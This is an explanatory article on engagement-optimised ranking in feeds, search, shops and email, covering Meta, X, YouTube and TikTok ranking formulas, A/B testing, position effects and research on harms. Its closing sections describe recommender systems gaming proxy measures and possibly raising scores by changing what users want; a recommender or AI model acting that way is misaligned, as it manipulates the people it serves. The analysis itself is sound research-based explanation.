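# Engagement-Optimised Ranking in Search, Social Media, Shopping and Email, and Its Harms to Users

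## What is engagement-optimised ranking, and why do companies use it?

Engagement-optimised ranking orders what people see online mainly by how likely each item is to make them click, like, reply, share, keep watching or come back another day. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all rely on it heavily, and related methods help to order search results, shop listings and email inboxes. A screen holds only a few items and people pay most attention to the first ones, so the order has considerable influence over what they read, watch and buy. Critics blame the practice for compulsive use, political hostility and harm to teenagers. The companies answer that it shows people what they find valuable, and much of the dispute is about how well clicks and viewing time measure that value.

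### From billions of items to one screen

Explore is a tab in Instagram, the photo and video app that Meta owns. It could show a user any of billions of items. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) explains that the software could score them all if it had unlimited computing power, but the screen has to fill at once, so the software narrows them down in rounds. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, a first search that takes little computing power fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos. These include items by authors the user has engaged with and items similar to ones the user has engaged with. A neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) compares them with the service's data about the user and keeps 100. A more complex network then orders the 100 by how likely the user is to respond, for instance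 with a like or a save. It predicts, among many other things, whether the user will look at a post for more than five seconds, watch more than 95% of a video, follow the author, or tap "Not Interested". The user sees the resulting grid of pictures but not the items that were left out. Meta's *ML Applications* says the early narrowing, from billions of items to a few hundred, takes hundredths of a second.

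Software of this kind is called a recommender system. It selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. One app can contain many of these systems. According to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), Instagram also uses predictions to decide which comments to show under a post, which notifications are important and whom a user might want to tag. Engagement is behaviour a service can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits. The ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build the system to maximise. On Explore, it consists mostly of engagement predictions, which a formula combines into one score per item.

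Personalisation means using data about a person to decide what that person sees. It usually accompanies engagement-optimised ranking, but either can exist without the other. Before visitors to the discussion site Reddit log in, when the site has little data about them, they see a "popular" feed that draws on views, clicks and shares. A chronological feed is personalised because it shows posts from the accounts a user follows, but the posts appear newest first and are not ranked by predictions of what the user will click. A law against personalisation would therefore apply to different products from a law against engagement ranking.

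Chronological feeds are easy to understand, and Facebook still offers one under its Feeds tab, but they work poorly when there are too many posts to read. Meta says in its description of Facebook's main feed that most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session. The company has an interest in making this argument, but it is hard to deny. Someone who follows several hundred friends, pages and groups and opens the app for ten minutes will miss most of the posts. Because a newest-first feed sorts only by time, they may miss a sister's wedding photos from the morning but see a shop's ninth post of the afternoon.

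Critics of engagement ranking accept that some ranking is unavoidable at this scale. In *Better Feeds*, a report by a working group of academics and people with industry experience, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that chronological order rewards accounts that post constantly, and that it cannot work at all on a service such as Netflix, where users do not follow anyone. The need is even clearer for search engines, since a list of matching pages in no useful order would be close to worthless. Ranking therefore helps users, but what it should optimise for is open to argument.

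### What people do and what they say they want

A company can infer its users' preferences from their recorded behaviour, or it can ask them what they want. Such stated preferences include survey answers, choices in the settings and requests to see less of something.

Recorded behaviour is often ambiguous. Moehring and colleagues point out that people comment on posts they dislike as well as posts they like, so a comment alone is weak evidence that its writer was glad to see the post. A long pause over a video might reflect interest, disgust or an unattended phone. People also tap and scroll on impulse, and according to some theories this makes engagement differ systematically from what they would want on reflection.

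Surveys can mislead too, because only some users answer them, and those users may not resemble the rest. People can also misjudge their own tastes or give the answer that flatters them. If someone asks for more documentaries but happily watches football every evening, it isn't clear that a feed full of football serves them badly.

In practice companies use both what people do and what they say. Facebook's feed uses over 100 prediction models, one of which estimates whether a user would call a post "worth your time" in a survey. Meta says the overall aim is to make the app valuable to people in the long term. It groups the main predictions by how well they indicate value, and the top group tends to affect the ranking most. That group includes predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time, and of whether the user wants to see more or less from an author. The "worth your time" prediction is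 in the second group. The system therefore takes account of what people say, but gives more weight to their behaviour.

### Why engagement became the usual target

Companies rank by engagement partly because engagement data is cheap to collect. Every visit to an app produces a record of scrolls, pauses and taps, and the user does not have to fill in anything. By contrast, platforms typically survey only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of items, then use those answers to predict what everyone else would have said. Moehring and colleagues say platforms use engagement data more than survey data because it is cheaper.

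Engagement also suits the way companies decide which changes to keep. The standard method is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to keep the present version of a product (group A) or get a new one (group B). Because assignment is random, a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce was probably caused by the new version. If group B does better on the chosen measure, the company gives the new version to everyone.

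Clicks are convenient because a company can detect small changes in them quickly. When it compares two groups of users, the chance variation in the difference between them (the standard error) is √(2p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of users who do the thing being measured and n is the number of people measured in each group. As an invented example, suppose each group has a million users and 5% of them click on some feature. The standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, so a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% is easy to detect. Now suppose the company measures satisfaction instead, one user in a thousand answers the survey, and half of those are satisfied. With 1,000 answers in each group, the standard error is over two percentage points, so a one-point improvement would be too small to distinguish from chance. Clicks also come in on the first day, so a large service can have its result within days,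 while regret, lost sleep or a decision to delete the app may take months to show.

In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, a review of 144 articles, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) note that platforms routinely run such trials to compare recommender systems and maximise engagement, and that outside researchers have only restricted access to the results. They also describe a weakness in the method. Users influence one another, so people in group A see and react to what people in group B do, and the two groups are never fully independent. A test that compares individuals could largely miss an effect that spreads through a whole community, such as a change in how people write their posts.

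Companies also use engagement-optimised ranking to make money. A service funded by advertising earns roughly the number of adverts it shows multiplied by their average price. Meta (2026) reported $60.80 billion of revenue for the second quarter of the year, of which $59.36 billion, or 98%, came from advertising. It showed 14% more adverts than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each. Together, these increases imply growth of about 28%, very close to the actual growth in its advertising revenue. Advertising also made up 98% of Meta's revenue in the third quarter, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

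The more time people spend in an app, the more adverts a company can show them. A company can also show more adverts by gaining users or placing adverts closer together, and Meta's results do not separate these causes. But daily users grew by only 3%, so most of the increase in adverts must have come from showing each person more. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% in the third quarter of that year, and on Threads, its text-based app, by 10%. It attributed the gain to content of higher quality and relevance. That may be right, but viewing time would also rise if the feed had simply become harder to stop using, and the figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

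Moehring and colleagues describe product teams rewarded for short-term gains in usage, and investors who favour companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. More engagement also produces more data for targeting adverts, which makes each advert more valuable. But a company that wears its users out will eventually lose them, so even a purely commercial service has some reason to consider long-term effects. Many systems, for instance, break up runs of similar items as a final step, because a repetitive feed may hold attention today but bore people over time. How much this concern restrains a company depends on whether anyone there measures those long-term effects.

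### The position effect

Ranking matters largely because people don't read the whole list before choosing. The position effect is the extra attention an item gets from being placed higher, whatever its quality.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a post's position using Reddit's popular feed. They saved five snapshots of the feed, ten posts each, and rotated the order so that each post appeared at every position but kept the same neighbours. 585 adult Reddit users in the United States each looked at three of these lists. They had two minutes per list to pick one to three posts they would like to read more about, and afterwards they rated several of the posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality.

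Moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 cut its odds of selection by about 40%, with estimates for the individual ranks running from 35% to 53%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the fall in plain probability is a little smaller. The raw counts work out at roughly 36% of viewers picking the top post, against 23% for a post in the lower half. For comparison, a participant's declared interest in a post's topic raised its odds by about 40%. Undoing a 40% cut takes a rise of about two-thirds, so in this experiment a place at the top seems to have been worth more than a topic the reader cared about. (A post from a community that the participant already visited did better than either, though that estimate is much less certain.)

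Chan and colleagues found that rank had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people rated a post. People also didn't notice that rank influenced their choices. When asked for their reasons, 94% named a post's content and 4.6% named its position. The most likely explanation is that people see the top posts first and have mostly chosen by the time they reach the bottom, rather than that they take a high rank as a recommendation.

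The setting was artificial. Participants looked at static screenshots, had to pick something, and saw only ten posts. On a phone, the tenth post is several swipes away and many people never reach it, so the effect could well be larger in daily use.

The position effect also makes clicks a less reliable measure for engagement-optimised ranking. The system uses clicks to estimate which items people want, but some of those clicks result from where it placed the items. If two posts are equally good, the one that starts higher will get more clicks, and a system that treats clicks as a measure of quality will keep it there. Chan and colleagues suggest occasionally shuffling the top posts, which would spread attention more evenly and make the signals depend less on placement. Chronological feeds also have a position effect, which favours whoever posted last.

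### What different products rank for

Search engines, shops and email services also order items by software, but their operators want different things from the user.

| Product | What the software orders | Behaviour that matters most | Main sources of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social feed | Posts, videos, suggested accounts | Viewing time, likes, comments, shares, return visits | Adverts between posts |
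| Search engine | Web pages and adverts that match a query | Clicks on results and on adverts | Advertisers, who usually pay per click |
| Online shop | Products | Purchases, and the clicks that lead to them | Sales or commission, plus fees from sellers for prominent places |
| Email | Messages that other people have sent to the user | Opening, replying, deleting, marking as spam | Subscriptions, or adverts in the inbox |

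A search engine has the advantage that users type in what they want. If the results page ignores their request, they will search again or switch to a rival. But the company earns money when someone clicks a paid result, and the position effect gives it a reason to put paid results where people look first.

The key signal in a shop is a purchase, which costs the user money and so is better evidence of wanting something than a like is. Moehring and colleagues still count purchases among the ambiguous signals, because people buy on impulse. In shops that charge sellers for prominence, the product that earns the shop the most from the top position may also not be the one that suits the buyer best.

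A social feed has no query or price to rank by, so it relies more than search, shopping or email on inferences from small, low-effort actions. Its operator usually earns more the longer a user stays, whereas a search company can profit from a visit that lasts seconds.

Email differs from search, social media and shopping because the user already receives everything the software sorts. Ranking decides which messages appear at the top and which go to a side tab or the spam folder. Users can discover its mistakes more easily than a feed's, because they tend to find out eventually about an unpaid bill or a missed invitation but rarely learn which posts a feed left out.

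## How does a social media feed choose what to show?

Most large social feeds choose what to show in four steps. The software gathers posts the user might want, predicts what the user would do with each one, combines those predictions into a score for each post, and then filters the list and inserts advertisements. X, known as Twitter until 2023, has published much of the code for its main feed, For You, so outsiders can study its version of these steps in unusual detail.

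### Gathering candidates

Like Instagram's Explore tab, X's feed starts with a shortlist. When Twitter first published its code in March 2023, the shortlist held roughly 1,500 posts, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). About half came from accounts the user followed. The rest came from accounts the user didn't follow, which the software found through communities of similar accounts and the network of links between users. A simple statistical model then trimmed the list before a larger, slower neural network scored the remaining posts.

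X has since rebuilt this stage. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on code that X released in August 2026, describes a component called Thunder that supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, search the rest of X. Phoenix represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and looks for posts that match the user well. The user's numbers depend partly on recent activity, so liking a few cat videos may change which posts reach the shortlist as well as how they rank.

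If no component fetches a post for the shortlist, it cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored. X also discards some posts before ranking, including duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts containing words the user has muted, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

### Predicting what the user will do

For every post left on the list, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions. On X these include liking, replying, reposting, following the author, copying the link, blocking the author and reporting the post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to read the August 2026 code, counts about sixty predictions per post, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at it.

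The network learns from records of what people did with posts they saw earlier. During training, software compares the network's predictions with the recorded behaviour and adjusts the network to reduce the errors. If the training works, people will reply in about 3% of the cases where the network predicts a 3% chance of a reply.

The position effect distorts these records. Zhao, Hong, Wei and colleagues built a partial remedy for YouTube, described in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019). They added a small component to the model to estimate how much a video's place on the screen contributed to its clicks, and left position out when the model ranked new videos.

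### The value model

The predictions alone do not produce a ranking, because one post may be likelier to get a like and another likelier to get a reply. The company has to decide how much each action is worth. It does so in the value model, which is usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a certain action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action.

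In 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5, as Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* records. Suppose the network makes these predictions about two posts:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 13.5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.185 | 0.06 |
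| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.425 | 0.05 |

Post A has a predicted 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. With weights of 0.5 for likes and 13.5 for replies, it scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.425 and ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the reply weight were 1, A would rank first, with 0.06 to B's 0.05. B ranks first only when the reply weight is above 1.5, so the company's choice of weight can change the order even when the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same.

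Li and Gao distinguish forecasting the probabilities, which a company can check against what users do, from setting the weights, which is a judgement about what the feed should reward. Because the score is a weighted sum, a higher probability of one action can make up for a lower probability of another at a fixed rate. Under the 2023 weights, one extra percentage point of reply probability was worth as much as 27 extra percentage points of like probability.

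A high weight may reflect how rare an action is rather than how much the company values it. Replies are much rarer than likes, so they would hardly affect the score if both had equal weights. In notes published with the 2023 weights, Twitter's engineers said they had originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally on average, and had since adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

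When X published its weights in August 2026, a report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5. Each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take that action, not the number of times others have already taken it. X puts the probability of a report, on average, at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like, so at those averages the report term takes away less than half of what the like term adds. Many readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and Social Media Today, a trade news site, also presented the weights as points per action. As Antipov explains, X's developers added a correction to the code the next day.

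For an unusual post, the report term can still outweigh the others. Under the August weights a reply counts for 5, so Post B scores 0.17 from likes and replies. If the network also predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user would report the post, it would lose 0.234 and its score would be negative.

The next table compares the August weights, as Antipov gives them, with those of April 2023. The 2023 penalties come from PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools and credits the penalties to Twitter's documentation.

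| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | Not listed | 5 |
| Sharing by copying the link | Not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested", muting or blocking | −74 for all negative feedback of this kind | −43.2, −58.8 and −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X also replaced the network that makes the predictions, and a weight can only be interpreted together with the probabilities it multiplies, so a row does not necessarily reflect a change of policy.

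The effect of re-weighting may also be smaller than the example of A and B suggests. Li and Gao built a simulation of the 2023 system and ran it on posts about the 2024 American election. Switching to the 2026 weights left the order of posts nearly unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order. They tried 2,083 sets of weights, and about 71% kept the correlation at 0.95 or higher, probably because posts with a good chance of one response tend to have a good chance of the others too. However, their model predicted just four actions, from 18 facts about the post, its author and the time of day. It used no information about the viewer, so re-weighting could matter more in X's personalised feed.

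### Filters, adjustments and advertisements

JOPR describes several adjustments that X makes to a post's score after calculating the weighted sum. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later ones keep less, but never below 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. X can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, which gives little-known accounts a chance to be seen. It also spreads out similar posts.

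X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. Suppose Post A comes from such an author and Post B from a stranger. A scores 0.05 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.25, while B keeps 75% of its 0.17, or about 0.13. A therefore ranks higher, even though the network's predictions would give B the higher score under the standard weights.

X then runs safety checks on the posts. It selects 50 posts but shows 35, because it expects the checks to remove some. The checks are stricter for strangers' posts than for posts from accounts the user follows. For instance, X applies one spam filter only to recommended posts, and that filter is designed to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. An author may therefore keep getting likes from followers while almost nobody else sees the post. Users often call this a "shadow ban",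 and the code shows one way it can happen without anyone at X singling out the account.

X adds advertisements last. Its software sorts the ranked posts by whether they are suitable to appear beside an advert, then arranges the feed so that adverts appear beside suitable posts. This can move ordinary posts up or down, so advertisers' requirements affect the order of posts as well as the space between them. If the user refreshes within three minutes, X may reuse the posts it has already scored, so the new feed can look much like the old one.

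### How the objectives changed

Facebook used a simpler formula in its early years. In 2010 its engineers presented EdgeRank, which took every recorded interaction with a post (an "edge", such as a like or a comment) and multiplied three numbers:

score = sum over all edges of (affinity × weight × time decay)

In EdgeRank, affinity measured how close the viewer was to the person who had interacted with the post, weight depended on the type of interaction, and decay made older interactions count for less. EdgeRank used past interactions, whereas a modern value model uses predictions of what the viewer will do next. Facebook had moved to machine learning by about 2011, and two years later its system used more than 100,000 factors.

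YouTube used to favour videos that got more clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. A viewer who clicked and left after ten seconds counted as much as one who watched to the end. In 2012 the company changed its recommendations, and later its search results, to favour videos that kept people watching.

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), three Google engineers, explained how to predict watch time in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. They trained a model to tell clicked videos from unclicked ones, but gave each click a weight equal to the time the viewer then spent watching. Unclicked videos each had a weight of one. The odds that such a model learns are:

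odds = total watch time ÷ number of times viewers saw the video without clicking

Because most people who see a video do not click on it, this is close to the average watch time per showing. Suppose YouTube shows an honest video 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for four minutes each. Its score is 200 minutes divided by 950 unclicked showings, or 0.21 minutes. A misleading video gets 100 clicks from 1,000 showings, but people leave after half a minute, so its score is 50 minutes divided by 900, or 0.06. Ranking by watch time therefore puts the honest video well ahead, even though the misleading one would rank first by clicks. But a long video can collect many minutes of watch time from people who did not much enjoy it. By 2019 YouTube's model also predicted likes, dismissals and other signs of satisfaction, as Zhao and colleagues describe, and engineers tuned by hand how much each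 prediction counted.

Facebook made its best-known change to the feed in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. He said the company expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) later published the points system for these interactions, taken from leaked documents, in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a "significant" comment or a message was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

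The points did not distinguish friendly interactions from hostile ones. An angry-face reaction, like the other emoji reactions, earned five points, while a like earned one. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, reports that Facebook cut the angry reaction to four points in 2018. The company cut it to zero in September 2020, after its own researchers had found that angry reactions were especially common on posts with misinformation and other low-quality content. It set the "love" and "sad" reactions at two. According to the leaked documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material and were as active as before, so removing this signal seems to have done the company little harm.

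TikTok's formula became public through another leak. Smith (2021), in the New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, described a document that TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written for non-technical colleagues. It gave this equation:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time and V is the value TikTok attaches to each. The formula has the same structure as Twitter's. The document did not include the values, and it described the equation as simplified. It listed the broader aims as bringing users back and keeping them watching. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine, but it is now five years old, and the current formula may well differ.

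### From hand-made features to sequences

Older ranking models relied on features designed by engineers, such as how often a user had liked a certain author's posts in the past month. Twitter's 2023 model used several thousand such features. Meta, YouTube and X have since adopted models that process a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model processes a sentence, so they can use the order of events. For example, someone who has watched three videos about moving house and then one about sofas probably wants something different from someone who watches sofa videos every day.

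Meta's engineers describe one such design in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, by Zhai, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2024). They treated recommendation as predicting what comes next in a long series of items and actions. Their largest model had 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, and improved the company's chosen metrics by 12.4% in live A/B tests. Quality rose predictably with the computing power used for training, as it does for language models, so companies have a reason to keep building larger recommenders.

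YouTube has gone further by adapting language models themselves. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe how they gave each video a short code, with similar videos getting similar codes. They then trained a language model on YouTube data to take a user's history and write out the codes of videos to recommend. In the first step of the pipeline, the model produces candidates directly instead of searching a large index for the closest match.

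On 20 January 2026, X released the code for its new ranking model, which is based on Grok-1, a language model from its sister company xAI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the model ranks posts from followed accounts and from the wider platform. X removed nearly all the hand-made features, and the model instead learns what is relevant from each user's likes, replies and other actions.

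X still uses a value model after this change. Its new network produces separate probabilities, which the company multiplies by weights and adds up. A larger model can predict replies more accurately, but the company still has to decide how much a reply should count. More accurate predictions could even make a badly chosen objective more harmful, because the feed would be better optimised for it.

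### What published code leaves out

The 2023 release showed the feed's general design but omitted much of what outsiders needed to predict its behaviour. Social Media Today reported that Twitter said it was withholding the training data and the model weights. "Model weights" usually means a network's parameters, which are separate from the few weights in the value model. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that the code lacked key parameters and lists of features. Fortune (2023) quoted a critic who called the release a political declaration.

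Outsiders who looked for the missing numbers reached different answers. One widely shared list gave likes a boost of 30 and replies a boost of 1, almost the reverse of the published value model. Those figures appear to come from an earlier stage that helped to fetch candidate posts. The NYU researchers used a document that made a reply worth 27 reposts, but the figure was 13.5 after Twitter updated the file in April.

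X's later releases filled many of the gaps. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in January 2026 to publish new code every four weeks. X (2026) lists a 15 May update that let outsiders run a version of the retrieval and ranking steps. The largest release came on 13 August. It contained the value model's weights, the filters and the code X uses to train Phoenix, and made the published codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began testing a tool that lets some users check whether X has given their account or posts labels that limit who sees them.

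X still has not released the training data. It supplied synthetic data instead, which lets people run the code but not reproduce what the live model has learned. According to an analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, data matters much more than code in a system like this. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because the patterns they learn come from users' behaviour.

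This makes it hard to find bias by reading the code. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk would not need to have a political slant written into the software. It would be enough for the model to learn that anger keeps people on the platform. The comment offers no evidence from measurements that this has happened, but its reasoning about the code is sound, because a network trained on engagement could favour angry posts even if the code never mentions anger.

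Published settings may also differ from the ones in use. Some of X's parameters depend on which experiment a user is in, and X could turn on features that are off by default in the repository. Readers have to trust X that the live system runs the same code. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk acknowledged the problem in July 2026, when he promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matches the live service.

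Researchers can get around some of these limits by studying what the feed shows. 404 Media (2026) describes one such study, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which found that X's feed put engagement ahead of everything else. Researchers can use these studies to detect effects that no one wrote into the code, but they usually cannot identify which part of the pipeline produced them.

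## Why might maximising engagement leave users worse off?

A feed can predict clicks and viewing time accurately and still leave users worse off if these are a poor guide to what is good for them. Theorists have proposed four ways this could happen: people may keep scrolling against their own wishes, a measure may stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once a company optimises for it, items may become more popular because they are already popular, and a system may score better by changing what its users want. Most of the support comes from mathematical models and simulations, which can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is.

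### Acting against one's own preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may wish the host would take them away. A host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it in both cases. The company in the paper's model aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only how much they consume, so it could make the same mistake even if it earned nothing from advertising.

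The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user carries on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account the time it expects to lose to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's judgement as the user's real interest.

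The model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the cost of the time an item takes, meaning what the user could have gained by doing something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

On average the reflective self benefits from 1/(1−q) items. After that it has had enough, but impulse holds the user for a further p/(1−p) items, which take time and give nothing back. This gives:

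items per visit = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net gain per visit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

This invented example starts with no impulse (p = 0). Each item takes time worth 1 to the user. Feed X gives a value of 1.1 per item, and the user continues after each item with probability 0.9, so an average visit lasts 10 items and the net gain is 10 × 0.1 = 1. Feed Y gives 2 per item, and the user continues with probability 0.5, so an average visit lasts 2 items and the net gain is 2 × 1 = 2. A company that goes by session length will choose X, although Y is twice as good for the user. Users stay longer on X because it takes longer to satisfy them, like a string of rambling tutorials in place of one clear one, and not because they lack self-control.

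Now suppose the company makes Feed Y more moreish, for instance by playing the next video automatically:

| Chance that impulse holds the user (p) | Items per visit | Net gain per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (would be 5) | 0 (would be −1) |

As p rises to two-thirds, visits double in length while the user's gain falls to zero. Just beyond that point, the reflective self decides the app is not worth opening, and engagement drops from four items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and it resembles a heavy user suddenly deleting an account. They prove that if a company can change only p, the value that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net gain.

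Engagement can also be a good guide to welfare. If the more moreish items are also more valuable, engagement and welfare may rise together at first, then diverge. If no item is very moreish and all are worth about the same, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best feed available. The paper likens such content to salad. How much of a real feed is salad has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the model.

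The model's user is also unusual in never forming habits and in having a reflective self that knows what an average visit will be worth, including the time it will waste. A real person who always underestimates how long they will stay might keep coming back when they would be better off quitting. It is also debatable whether the reflective self's judgement should be final, because, like a survey answer, it can be wrong about what the person enjoys.

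In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that algorithms trained on behaviour miss people's preferences wherever psychological biases drive their choices. Kleinberg and Raghavan also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't independent support. Field measurements of overuse and an audit that asked Twitter users which posts they wanted provide better tests. Companies could also run their own tests by showing users break reminders. If many people leave as soon as a reminder appears, impulse was probably keeping them there.

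### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A school that drills its pupils for an exam can raise their marks without teaching them much more. Similarly, viewing time may be a fair sign of a good video, but it becomes a less reliable one once a company starts choosing videos for their viewing time.

Choosing posts by viewing time partly selects for things other than usefulness. Suppose a post's viewing time is the sum of its usefulness and its "hook", such as a cliffhanger, and that the two are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread. If the company picks the posts with the longest viewing times, about half of their advantage will come from the hook. If hooks have three times the spread of usefulness, the hook's share rises to about nine-tenths. The chosen posts are still more useful than average,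 so in this example viewing time overstates the benefit to users, but selecting on it does not harm them. For users to end up worse off, the hook must harm them, for example by taking time they would rather have spent elsewhere, or the most useful posts must tend to have weak hooks.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains why machine learning is prone to this. A performance measure specifies the result a system should achieve, but not which ways of achieving it are acceptable. For example, a feed can raise viewing time by finding better videos or by favouring ones that take ten minutes to reach the point, and both count equally.

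Companies can respond by changing the measure, as YouTube did when it replaced clicks with watch time and Facebook did when it stopped rewarding angry reactions. But the new measure is still a proxy, so it can fail too. Goodhart's law does not predict how quickly or badly a measure will fail, so it cannot by itself show that a feed is harmful, but it is a reason to check for harm using other evidence.

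### Popularity that feeds on itself

The position effect can create a loop in which a post stays near the top because it started there. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) examines what this loop does when some users respond more actively than others.

To measure how people behave when the ranking is random, the researchers first showed 432 people in the United States ten articles about the same news event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each person clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it, then repeated this until they had covered four contested topics, including vaccination and immigration. An article was about 9% more likely to be clicked for each place it moved up, so the top article was 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the tenth.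 People favoured articles from their own political side. Those with the most extreme views were also the most likely to say they would like or share the article they had clicked on, at about 50%, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

In the model, a click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a bonus. If the bonus is large, articles that appeal to the most extreme users rise to the top of the ranking. More moderate users on the same side then click on these articles, partly because they are ranked highly, and those clicks keep the articles at the top. Personalisation strengthens the effect because clicks from users on the other side no longer counteract it.

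To test this, D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 1,534 people to use 24 separate rankings that changed with each response. Half of the rankings counted only clicks and put the articles in the same order for everyone. The other half had a separate order for left-wing, centrist and right-wing users, and gave a like or share 100 extra points. In these personalised rankings, left-wing and right-wing users both clicked about 20% more on the most extreme articles from their own side, and the extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly.

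The experiment changed personalisation and the bonus together, so it cannot separate their effects. In the simulations, each had an effect on its own, and the effect of personalisation was larger. The bonus was also extreme, since one like counted as much as 100 further clicks. There were only three rankings for each combination of topic and method, so chance could have considerably affected the results. The results support the claim that a popularity loop can change what people read, but the experiment measured clicks, not opinions or satisfaction, and some readers may have been happy with the more extreme articles.

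The experiment also used a fixed set of articles, whereas creators on a real platform can see what ranks well and make more of it. The supply would change even if nobody did this deliberately, because creators whose style suits the ranking gain an audience and continue, while others give up. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the 2018 change to the feed had led it to shift from about half negative posts to 80% negative, according to Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article on the leaked Facebook documents. Those figures were the party's own estimate, and it was convenient for the party to blame Facebook. Creators' responses can also help users, as when a switch to ranking by watch time makes misleading thumbnails less profitable. An ordinary A/B test will largely miss both the harmful and the helpful responses, because users in both groups choose from the same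 pool of posts.

### Systems that change what people want

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that a feedback loop can distort recommendations even if users' tastes never change. A more troubling possibility is that a system scores better by changing users' tastes.

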